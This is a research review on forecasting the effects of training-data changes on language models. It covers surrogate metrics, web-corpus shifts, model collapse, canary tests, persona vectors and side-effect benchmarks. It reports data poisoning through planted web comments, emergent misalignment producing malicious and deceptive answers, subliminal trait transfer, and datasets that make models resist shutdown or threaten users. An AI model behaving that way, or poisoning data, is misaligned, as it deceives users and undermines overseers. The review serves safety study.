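An indicator is useless if it does not respond to the intervention, however well it otherwise tracks the outcome. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* discusses checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that improve longer-term survival but barely change the time before a patient's cancer grows. OpenAI's goblins did not lower any test score, so a developer watching only those scores would have missed the problem. A developer can check an indicator by training proxy models with and without the intervention, repeating each run with different random starting points, and seeing whether the indicator differs more between the two groups than between runs of the same recipe.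 If it does not, the developer has learned little, because a real effect might show up elsewhere.

An early indicator is more credible if it has predicted the outcome across past models. It is more credible still if changes in the indicator have predicted changes in the outcome across past interventions, since differences in model size or in how carefully they were trained can produce a correlation between models. Sigerson and colleagues report that validating a surrogate requires running some experiments to the end, and that estimating an index from experiments alone requires at least as many experiments as the index has components. The experiments that run to the end are also a biased sample, because teams stop changes that look bad early on. A developer that never trains a large model on an unpromising recipe will have the same gap in its records, and will know least about how well the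 indicator detects harm.

This kind of evidence can also go out of date. In advanced bowel cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the cancer grew once predicted its effect on survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. Buyse and colleagues report an R² of only 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. By then, patients had more treatments available after their cancer grew. A change in post-training could similarly weaken a developer's indicator.

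The intervention may also affect the outcome in a way the indicator doesn't capture, as the test descriptions did in the invented example. Statistics help little with this before the outcome is known, so someone has to read the altered data and ask what else a model could learn from it. Each plausible answer suggests another measurement. For example, Anthropic's business training might have looked fine on a bargaining test, so it would have been sensible to test honesty towards suppliers as well.

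Even a good indicator can stop working once people start optimising it. An expert in the study by Sigerson and colleagues gave the example of a platform that finds that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60. A team can then raise the 7-day figure by sending users a notification every 7 days, which breaks the connection that made the figure useful. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after only one month, a surrogate index gave nearly the same estimates as 18 months of actual revenue, but policies chosen to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy.

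A developer that tries 50 data recipes and keeps the one with the best safety score is optimising for the score, even if nobody intends to cheat. The winner is likely to be a recipe whose documents happen to resemble the test. To guard against this, the developer can keep a second test of the same behaviour, in a different format, and not use it to choose the recipe. If the winning recipe does much better than the rest on the first test but no better on the second, its advantage is probably specific to the first test rather than a sign of safer behaviour.

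## Measuring whether the change reached the training data

It makes sense to check that a set of documents reached the training data before asking how they will affect a model. Anyone who cannot search that data has to rely on public web archives before the model exists and on the model's answers afterwards.

### Comparing dated snapshots of the web

Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot of the web about once a month. Researchers measure a corpus shift, a change over time in what a corpus contains, by drawing a random sample of pages from each snapshot, counting the same feature in each sample and comparing the counts.

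The count can be as simple as the frequency of a word. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 490,000 English pages from 49 snapshots. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to 11.2 in the first half of 2026. The frequency of a list of words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 11.9 to 26.0. But it had peaked at 28.2 in the second half of 2025, while the share of .com pages flagged by an AI detector kept rising, from 6.6% to 9.4%. Someone tracking only the word list would have thought machine writing was declining. Newer models may use those words less, or people may edit them out.

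Researchers identify the topics in a corpus with a classifier that assigns each page a subject. They measure duplication by looking for long runs of identical words in different documents. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) uses both methods to study what happens to a corpus after websites block crawlers.

Two snapshots may also differ because the crawler does not visit the same sites every time. Researchers can correct for this by dividing pages into groups, such as long English pages on small .com sites, and giving each group the same weight in every snapshot.

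### How much of the web machines write

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate so far, based on 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

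Detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that AI wrote. Let *s* be the fraction of AI pages that a detector catches and *f* the fraction of human pages that it flags by mistake. Then

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Old snapshots are good for measuring *f* because language models wrote hardly any web text before 2022, so nearly every flag there must be an error. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, but on the old snapshots it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered by website, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

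The other rate is harder to estimate because nobody knows which recent pages AI wrote. The team relied on labelled test collections, where the main detector detected between 66% and 100% of English AI text but only 36% of AI text in other languages. Most of the non-English pages were in languages the test collections did not cover, so the non-English estimate is much less certain than the English one.

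| Source | Pages covered | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Visokay and colleagues | No English, August 2026 | 17% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |

The two figures for English pages, 33% and 10%, are far apart, although both teams used versions of the same detector. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct their 10% for detector errors. Their detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and if it caught 72% of AI text, as it did in one of Visokay and colleagues' tests, the corrected share would be (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01), or 13%, which closes only a small part of the gap. The teams also used different thresholds for flagging a page, and Visokay and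 colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removes login screens and menus that would otherwise count as not AI-written. Because the two figures differ so much, the share of AI-written pages is less certain than the trend.

A snapshot contains old pages as well as new ones, so the share among new pages is higher. The 35% figure is for pages with a publication date in their code, but the Pew Research Center, which published the study, found such dates on only 10–15% of pages. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that in an analysis of 65,000 web addresses by the firm Graphite, AI and human articles had been roughly equal in number since November 2024. Both figures are well below the 90% of online content that AI would generate by 2026 according to a forecast Axios attributes to a 2022 Europol report.

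The share in a training set may differ from all of these. Visokay and colleagues estimate 29.5% for .com pages but only about 6% for .edu and .gov pages, and 27.5% for the least-linked sites but 11.6% for the most-linked. A data recipe that favours universities and well-known publishers would take in less machine text than the web average. A developer can measure the share in its own training set by running the detector on the documents it keeps.

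### The flood of papers at arXiv

arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, shows how fast one source can change. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The previous doubling had taken eight years. Submissions in its AI category grew more than sixfold in the same two years, as Avasthi (2026) notes in a critical post about arXiv's response.

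In response, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month since 1 October 2026, including rejected papers. It wanted to relieve its moderators, not improve training data, but limiting what scientists can post also changes the text available to later models.

The first month gives little sign that the cap worked. Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only 1%, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. One month's figures can easily vary by that much. Counting papers from people who used to submit three or more a month would be more informative, because the cap directly restricts only them. That count could still mislead, because the cap applies to the submitter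 and not to every author, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit.

These counts don't measure how many of the papers AI wrote or how good the papers are. A developer worried about quality would have to sample papers from before and after the rise and have specialists grade them without knowing the dates.

### Model collapse

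The best-known fear about machine-written text is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) argued that rare things disappear first. Suppose one web page in 10,000 mentions a certain dialect. A model writes 10,000 new pages, and the next model trains only on those. Even if the first model reproduces every frequency perfectly, the chance that no page mentions the dialect is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model in the line can recover the dialect.

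The team tested this by fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, having it write a replacement dataset of the same size, training the next model on that dataset, and repeating the process. Later models increasingly wrote text that the first model would have found likely, but they also made some errors that it would never have made. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

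*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested adding each generation's text to the existing data instead of replacing that data, and the models did not collapse. Keeping the older data is closer to how developers work, since they can still use Common Crawl snapshots from 2019. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse. They argue that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as developers deleting all earlier data, but they consider the loss of rare material a real threat.

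The review *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more pessimistic result, a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. This need not contradict the accumulation results. A model's error can stay within a limit, avoiding dramatic collapse, and still be higher than it would have been with clean data.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, ran the largest practical test, with more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, a mix of one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster than ordinary pages alone. Textbook-style text that a model wrote from keywords did worse. A mix with one third of this text eventually beat ordinary web text, but a mix with two thirds did not. Rephrased pages may be safer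 because they keep what a person wrote. The study covers only one generation of training, so it cannot show whether small declines in quality build up over several.

Total collapse looks unlikely while most web pages are still human-written and the old snapshots remain available. It is more plausible that rare knowledge could disappear gradually, which is harder to notice because a model's average loss can improve at the same time. Developers could watch for this by measuring each new model's loss on a fixed set of human texts about obscure subjects, all written before 2022 and kept out of training.

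### What crawler opt-outs cost later models

Site owners who block AI crawlers also intervene on the training corpus, by withholding documents from it. Fan and colleagues tracked the sites that lose the most documents when a developer obeys these blocks. One of these sites was already blocking ByteDance's crawler in 2021. Blocks on OpenAI's crawler began to appear in mid-2023, and by mid-2024 the sites were blocking more of the large technology companies. Obeying the blocks would have removed 5–7% of the tokens in three major web corpora in April 2024, and 8% of FineWeb-Edu, a widely used set of educational pages, in January 2025.

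Common Crawl's older snapshots still contain pages from sites that have since opted out, because it applies a site's rules only at the time of the crawl. Fan and colleagues removed those pages too, then trained one model of 1.5 billion parameters on the full corpus and another on the reduced one, using 100 billion tokens for each. On ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% and the one trained on the reduced corpus averaged 42.8%.

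The small advantage for the reduced corpus comes entirely from one test, Winogrande, where the model trained on it scored 57.5% and the model trained on the full corpus scored 52.2%. Guessing would score 50%. Without Winogrande, the full corpus leads by 0.3 points. Only one model was trained on each corpus, so neither difference means much, and it is reasonable to conclude that any effect on general knowledge was too small to detect. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well made almost no difference. The model trained on the reduced corpus did worse on questions drawn from tables and lists and on questions designed to mislead. In a separate experiment, restoring blocked medical pages late in training improved medical knowledge.

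Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment measures the effect of training on different text, not less text. A company that already uses all the text it can collect would also be affected by having 8% less of it. The blocking data end in March 2025, and the effect could be larger now if more specialist publishers have opted out since.

Blocking crawlers is a weak way for a newspaper to keep its articles out of a model's training data. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times article. With every site that blocked crawlers removed, 0.267% still did, mostly because other sites had republished the articles.

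### Testing for inclusion from outside

Someone planning to publish text can estimate its chance of reaching the training data by running it through filters that developers have made public. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested reader comments this way, replacing real comments in archived pages with their own text, without posting anything online. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted ones, and the Olmo 3 filters passed 5.5% of those. Together, these rates mean an inserted comment would survive on about 0.13% of all pages. Text in online adverts had practically no chance, because it does not appear in the plain text that crawlers save.

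If the developer releases its corpus, anyone can search it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of computer-generated nonsense. Two Common Crawl snapshots had captured 36 pages from one maze, and one of those pages was also in FineWeb, a public corpus built from those snapshots. FineWeb's language filter had rated the nonsense as English with a confidence of 0.985. One page in 36 is a survival rate of 3%, but with so few pages the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 15%.

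Most companies keep their training data private, so outsiders have to test the finished model. One method is to plant a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it almost certainly trained on text containing it. A model that can't complete the code may still have trained on it, but too few times to memorise it.

A more sensitive test compares the planted text with alternatives the author could have planted but didn't. Suppose the charity with the AI stories writes 1,000 strings of twelve random words. It picks one at random, puts it in its stories and keeps the other 999 private. After the model is released, the charity measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings. The unused strings average 11.2 bits per token, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the published one has a loss of 10.8. Three unused strings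 have lower losses, so the published string ranks fourth lowest.

If the stories never reached the training data, nothing distinguishes the published string from the others, and it is equally likely to land at any rank. The probability of ranking fourth or better by luck is

*p* = (3 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.004

This is good evidence that the model was trained on the string. The evidence would be weaker if the charity had tested 20 models and reported only the best result, since the chance of getting at least one such result by luck would then be 8%.

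Many commercial models do not provide the probabilities that this test needs. The charity could instead pick one of four names at random for a minor character in each of 20 stories, then ask the model, with web search switched off, which name is right. A model that was guessing would get five right on average, and 11 or more only about four times in 1,000. A bias towards some names would not change these odds, because the charity chose at random. Randomising which stories to publish could also help to estimate their effect on the model's behaviour.

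Such tests need the planted text to be repeated many times. Meeus and colleagues, in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), hid invented sequences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Existing methods could not detect that the model had trained on sentences repeated 100 times. With longer sequences repeated 1,000 times, a test could pick the trained sequence out of a pair about 75% of the time. But if an author plants enough copies to make a sequence detectable, deduplication may remove most of them.

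Without planted text, the usual approach is membership inference, which guesses that a model trained on a document if its loss on that document is low. But nobody knows what the loss would have been if the model hadn't trained on the document. A dull press release gets a low loss because it is predictable, even if it was never in the training data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues found that these methods barely beat random guessing in most settings, since large models usually train on each document only once or a few times. Some apparent successes came from comparing older documents with newer ones, which mainly tests the model's knowledge of recent events.

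A story posted shortly before a model's announced training cutoff may have missed the training data. *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) measured models' loss on successive versions of the same Wikipedia articles to find the month whose versions each model predicted best. This effective cutoff was often earlier than the developer's announced cutoff, partly because new web snapshots contain many old copies of pages.

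### Writing for future models

Some people write partly so that future models will learn from them. In *You Should Write More Online*, Gwern argues that people who stop publishing are erasing their values and preferences from later models, and says he would pay to have his website included in training data. As evidence that writing can have an effect, he points to a "Gwern" mentor character that some models adopt when a conversation turns to language models. An observer known as Janus traces the character to Gwern's early essays on GPT-3. This explanation is anecdotal but plausible, because few people were writing about language models at the time.

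Scott Alexander is more doubtful. His Astral Codex Ten essay *Writing For The AIs* distinguishes three aims: passing on knowledge, spreading opinions, and leaving enough text for an AI to imitate the author. He thinks the first is worthwhile for a few years, until models can review the evidence themselves. He doubts the second would work, because companies train models to be neutral on sensitive subjects like religion, and because one essay is a tiny part of everything written about those subjects. He finds the third creepy.

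Chatbots sometimes refer Alexander to his own blog posts. This doesn't show that his writing got into the training data, because a chatbot with web search could find the posts without having trained on them.

A dispute about propaganda has the same ambiguity. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, accused a Russian network called Pravda of publishing millions of articles to influence chatbots. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Later that year, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al.) reported that only 5% of the chatbot answers it examined repeated disinformation and 8% cited sites linked to the Kremlin. It concluded that chatbots cited those sites mainly when reputable sources had written little on the subject. Part of the difference arises because NewsGuard worded some of its questions to elicit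 the false claims.

When a chatbot links to a recent article, it probably found the link through live search, because models rarely reproduce a working address from memory. To test whether training had an effect, researchers could switch search off and put the same questions to models whose training data end before the articles appeared and to models whose data end after. If only the later models repeat a claim, it probably came from the training data, though not necessarily from that network.

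Planted text can shift a model's preferences in controlled experiments, but the shift may not survive fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a dose of one token in 100,000, about the most the charity could hope for in the Olmo 3 mix, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 11 percentage points more often than an untouched model did. After ordinary fine-tuning, the difference was 2 points, which could be noise because the team tested each pair of companies with only 20 questions. Even at 100 times the dose, the difference fell from 19 points to 3. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, 7 of 19 points remained.

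## Predicting behaviour from the data before training on it

A developer can search its own training data to find out which documents it contains, and can then ask what a model would learn from them. Two discoveries from 2025 show why reading the documents, the obvious method, is not enough to answer that.

Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour that spreads far beyond the subject of the training data. In the original experiment, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises, Betley and colleagues trained models to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the prompts requested for teaching. A reviewer could have spotted the insecure code but would probably not have predicted the malicious advice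 or deception. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports the effect in models of many families and sizes, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's data, even though a reviewer would see no sign of the trait there. For example, a teacher that loves cats writes lists of numbers, and a student that trains on them comes to love cats too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes the original finding, in which both models had to share the same base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats as its favourite in 57–80% of answers, but the Llama student did so in only a few percent. Predicting a student's behaviour therefore requires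 considering the model as well as the data.

### Persona vectors

Several methods look for warning signs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced one such method, persona vectors, in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in the space of possible activations that corresponds to a trait, such as evil or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted them like this:

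1. Instruct the model to be evil, then to be harmless, wording the instruction in five ways, and collect its answers to the same 20 questions.
2. Have a second model score the answers, and keep only those that are coherent and show the intended trait.
3. Average the activations at one layer of the model over each group of answers, and subtract one average from the other: v = h(evil) − h(harmless).

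Adding v to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, should make its answers more evil. If it does, this confirms that the direction is related to the trait.

To screen a dataset, a developer runs it through the model before training, averages the activations to get h, and calculates how far h lies along v, which is the projection h · v / |v|. Suppose a toy model has only two activations and v = (3, 4), which has length 5. A dataset with average activations of (2, 1) has a projection of (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. If a comparable ordinary dataset has a projection of 1, the candidate dataset leans towards the trait. After training, the developer can ask the old and new models neutral questions and check whether the new model's activations have shifted along v.

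*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of prediction on data that was false but not harmful. The team fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. Before training, the more wrong the data was, the further it projected along the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. After training, the model had shifted furthest along these same three of the eight vectors measured. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level of wrongness to over 60% at the worst.

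In a harder test, the team made two datasets for each of 12 facts, both asserting the same falsehood. One contained answers from a model instructed to state the falsehood and never admit it was false. The other contained answers from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. The instructed answers caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, yet both datasets had similar projections on every trait. The projections could therefore be used to detect that the data was false, but not to predict which version would do more harm. Llama Guard, an ordinary safety filter, flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset.

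The harm correlated with the model's remaining belief in the true fact, estimated from its activations. The more a model still favoured the truth internally after training on the instructed answers, the worse it behaved (r = 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another). This measurement can't be used for a forecast because it requires training the model first, but the wrong-answer experiments suggest one that can be made before training. In each of the four subjects, the less the model believed the answers before training, the more misaligned it became afterwards, with correlations above 0.8 on the first set of questions. Each correlation rests on only a handful of datasets, but a developer about to teach a model new facts could check with little effort how strongly it believes the facts they would replace.

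Projections can also score single examples. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions can weaken a model's refusals, and *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the weakened models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but comply more readily. The paper scored each training example by its projection onto the direction that separates complying with a harmful request from refusing it. Training on the highest-scoring examples, which projected furthest towards compliance, made models less safe, while training on the lowest-scoring ones largely preserved their safety.

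Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt the theory behind persona vectors. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one misaligned model to another. A simpler measure, the distance between a test question and the training data in the original model's activations, predicted where bad behaviour would appear. The trained model gave more evil answers to questions closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness (0 means the two rankings are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other). This measure could help a developer choose which questions to test, even if the persona theory is wrong.

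Researchers can also calculate what the first step of training would do. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used the starting weights to estimate how insecure-code data would shift a model's scores on groups of test prompts. The estimates correlated at about 0.79 with the shifts that training produced, and the correlation was about as strong after 20 steps as after 375.

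### MDF: using the data itself as the vector

Persona vectors require someone to name a trait and collect examples of it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, skipped that step with a method called Manipulating Data Features (MDF). They ran each of the *n* training examples through the untrained model, recorded the activations at the last token, and averaged them:

h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

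Then they asked the same untrained model a test question, such as "What is your favourite animal?", and added the average to its activations *a* at every layer:

new activations = a + α × h

The number α sets how strongly the data influences the answer. The forecast is the share of answers that show the behaviour, which here means naming a particular animal, person or place. The method involves no training, so forecasting a preference for pandas took about 450 seconds of processor time, compared with about 2,500 for fine-tuning the model.

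The team tested MDF on four datasets that carried hidden preferences, after filtering out anything that seemed related to the targets. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Preference | Before training | MDF's prediction | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

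Two forecasts are close, one is far too low, and the one for New York is in the wrong direction. The table does not support Wang and colleagues' claim that MDF "reliably captures the direction and magnitude" of such changes. MDF predicted a rise of between 7 and 13 percentage points every time, while the real changes ranged from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 89. It predicted almost the same rise for Reagan as for pandas, though training increased the preference for Reagan over five times as much. Always predicting a rise of 10 points, without using the data, would have given an average error of 43 points, compared with 40.5 for MDF.

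The team also tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, so these were not blind forecasts. In their safety tests, "best" seems to have meant highest, whether or not it was the most accurate. For one set of harmless instructions, MDF predicted 46.9% unsafe answers with α = 1 and 52.1% with α = 2. The team reported 52.1%, although the rate after training was 44.9%. If they used the same rule for New York, MDF could never have predicted a fall, because α = 0 leaves the model unchanged and the highest result can't be lower than that. In a fair test, they would choose α using some datasets and keep it fixed when forecasting the results for others. This would not fix the Reagan forecast, because predictions peaked at around 22% and larger values of α made the model's answers nonsensical.

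The New York result is partly explained by the fact that fine-tuning on a control dataset without the hidden preference also cut the model's preference for New York, to 0.8%. Compared with that control, the biased data raised the preference slightly. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neutral fine-tuning data can also shift preferences, and that initially strong preferences fluctuate most. It is therefore better to forecast the difference between training on the altered data and training on similar data without the alteration.

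Steering predicts subliminal learning better when researchers already know the trait and have access to the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that when steering with a teacher's vector could not bring out a trait, the student did not learn that trait either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared 102 dog-loving teachers built from one small model. The better a teacher's vector could steer the student, the more of the preference the student tended to pick up (rank correlation 0.80). But across different student models, the strength of the teacher's preference explained only 12–44% of the variation in how much they picked up. A developer screening a dataset from an unknown source would not have the teacher or know which trait to look for.

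### Value representations

Side effects also matter when developers train for good qualities. *Predicting Alignment Generalization With Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues tried to predict how training a model on one value, such as honesty, would change how well it follows other values.

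They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Let *a* be a model's average score for following value 2 in these scenarios before training, and *a′* its score after training on value 1. The generalisation score is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls

If training on honesty raises a model's kindness score from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half of the remaining gap to 1, so G = 0.5. If kindness falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the model loses half of its score, so G = −0.5. The team measured G for the effect of training on each of 49 values on all 66 values, using four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and two training methods for each model.

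To predict these scores, they had the untrained model write answers that supported each value and answers that opposed it. The difference in average activations between the two sets gave a persona vector for the value. They predicted that training on one value would help another most when the two vectors pointed in similar directions. The best methods based on activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with G, while comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05. Comparing the text of the answers also did much better than comparing the descriptions, so much of the improvement came from using examples of behaviour.

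Methods that predict the effects of training from the similarity between two vectors could reach a correlation of at most about 0.89. This is because the similarity is the same in both directions, but training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

If the quantities follow roughly normal distributions, a method with a correlation of 0.45 correctly predicts which of two training effects will be larger about 65% of the time. Descriptions would be right about 52% of the time, and a method at the ceiling about 86%. The vectors could help a developer decide which side effects to test first, but they are too inaccurate to replace the tests.

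The same vectors gave some indication of which sets of values a model would keep to. Liu and colleagues trained 64 models on different sets of six values, then inserted messages into the conversation that violated those values. Models whose values had more similar vectors were more likely to keep to them afterwards (rank correlation 0.43).

### Can people or models predict side effects?

Ye and colleagues built DSSE-1, a collection of datasets with surprising side effects, to test prediction methods. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and talking as if it were the nineteenth century. Each dataset was meant to produce one of these behaviours while looking like ordinary post-training data and giving a reader no reason to expect it.

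The team searched for such datasets in four ways. In one, which resembled selective breeding, a language model wrote short descriptions of possible datasets and turned each into about 150 questions and answers. The team fine-tuned a small model on each dataset and scored the dataset on its effect, its naturalness and how well it hid the effect. The best descriptions went on to the next round, where the language model made small changes to them. Another method trained a model to rewrite real training examples so that training on them would encourage the behaviour. The other two used subliminal learning.

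The searches produced 9,119 candidates. A search can exploit the quirks of the model that judges it, so a stronger model judged the behaviour again and confirmed the effect for 6,575 candidates (72%). One of these datasets contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

The team then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read samples from 64 of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Four failed an attention check, which left 168 predictions from 21 people. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, did the same task.

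| What counts as correct | Guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour the search aimed for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The team had planned to use the stricter rule, but adopted the more generous one after finding that many datasets caused several behaviours. The generous rule inflates the scores of anyone who guesses a common behaviour. Since 67% of the datasets made models resist shutdown, giving that answer every time would have scored about 67%, slightly better than the researchers did. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour. It beat the researchers by a large margin under either rule, but the stricter one better reflects how often it identified the specific effect.

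These percentages don't carry over to ordinary data, because the search favoured datasets whose side effects language models failed to predict. The study also deliberately mixed easier and harder datasets, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had rated their difficulty, so its score depends partly on how many easy ones the team included. People might do better on ordinary data, where many side effects are obvious. The collection shows that surprising side effects exist, but not how common they are, because the team searched for them.

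DSSE-1 also contains no harmless datasets, so a forecaster can't raise a false alarm by predicting an effect where there is none. False alarms would matter in practice. Suppose a developer screens 1,000 datasets, 20 of which have a harmful side effect. If the screening method catches 80% of the harmful datasets and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, it would flag 16 harmful datasets and 196 harmless ones, so more than 90% of its alarms would be false.

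*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to this one. It contains over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure, such as deception. In the test set, the answer was yes only about 22% of the time. On an equal mix of yes and no cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time, no better than guessing. Choosing between eight effects when one is known to occur is apparently much easier than judging whether anything will go wrong.

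A more structured approach worked better than prompting frontier models directly. One language model searched the dataset for corrupting patterns and wrote a report, and another rated how strongly the data encouraged each failure. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how often that failure had followed earlier fine-tuning and how prone the target model already was to it. Given one case in which the failure appeared and one in which it did not, this method assigned the first a higher probability 80% of the time, compared with 48–65% for directly prompted frontier models. Removing the examples it flagged often improved models' answers to multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

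Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared forecasts with experiments that take little compute. They fine-tuned three models to show each of 24 traits and measured the effect on the other 23. Some effects were unexpected. For example, training models to be more cooperative also made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, which did not see the results, had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the measured effects. Instructing a model to show a trait and then measuring its other traits gave a correlation of 0.58, and fine-tuning other models on the same data gave 0.71. The instruction test takes so little compute that it can be run on almost any planned dataset, provided someone can say which trait the data teaches.

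Some of the prediction can be done after a first fine-tuning run. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on bad medical advice. The rate of unsafe answers to medical questions predicted the rate for questions about home repairs, and the relation was nearly the same across the models. Predictions of unsafe behaviour in models left out of the calculation had a median R² of 0.67. This does not help a developer decide whether to start the run, but it reduces the number of subjects to test afterwards.

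### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Nearly all this evidence comes from fine-tuning, often on very small datasets. Hunter and colleagues used 50 examples per trait, and Ye and colleagues about 150 per dataset. None of these studies tested whether the methods can predict the effect of changing a small part of a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens, as a developer might.

A low proportion of altered documents would be a problem for MDF in particular. If altered documents make up 1% of a corpus, they shift the average activations by only 1% of the difference between altered and ordinary text. A developer could average the altered documents alone, but the forecast would then describe a model trained only on those documents. Wang and colleagues tested only datasets made up entirely of biased examples, and expect mixtures to be harder.

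A model also starts pretraining with random weights, so at first it has no persona vectors to project the data onto. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable ones in Olmo 3 after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. These early vectors could still steer the finished assistant, although they pointed in a noticeably different direction from the final ones. A developer could therefore pause a run early, extract the vectors and screen the rest of the corpus, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not test this. Tice and colleagues' results after post-training also suggest that a correct forecast for the pretrained model could still be wrong for the assistant.

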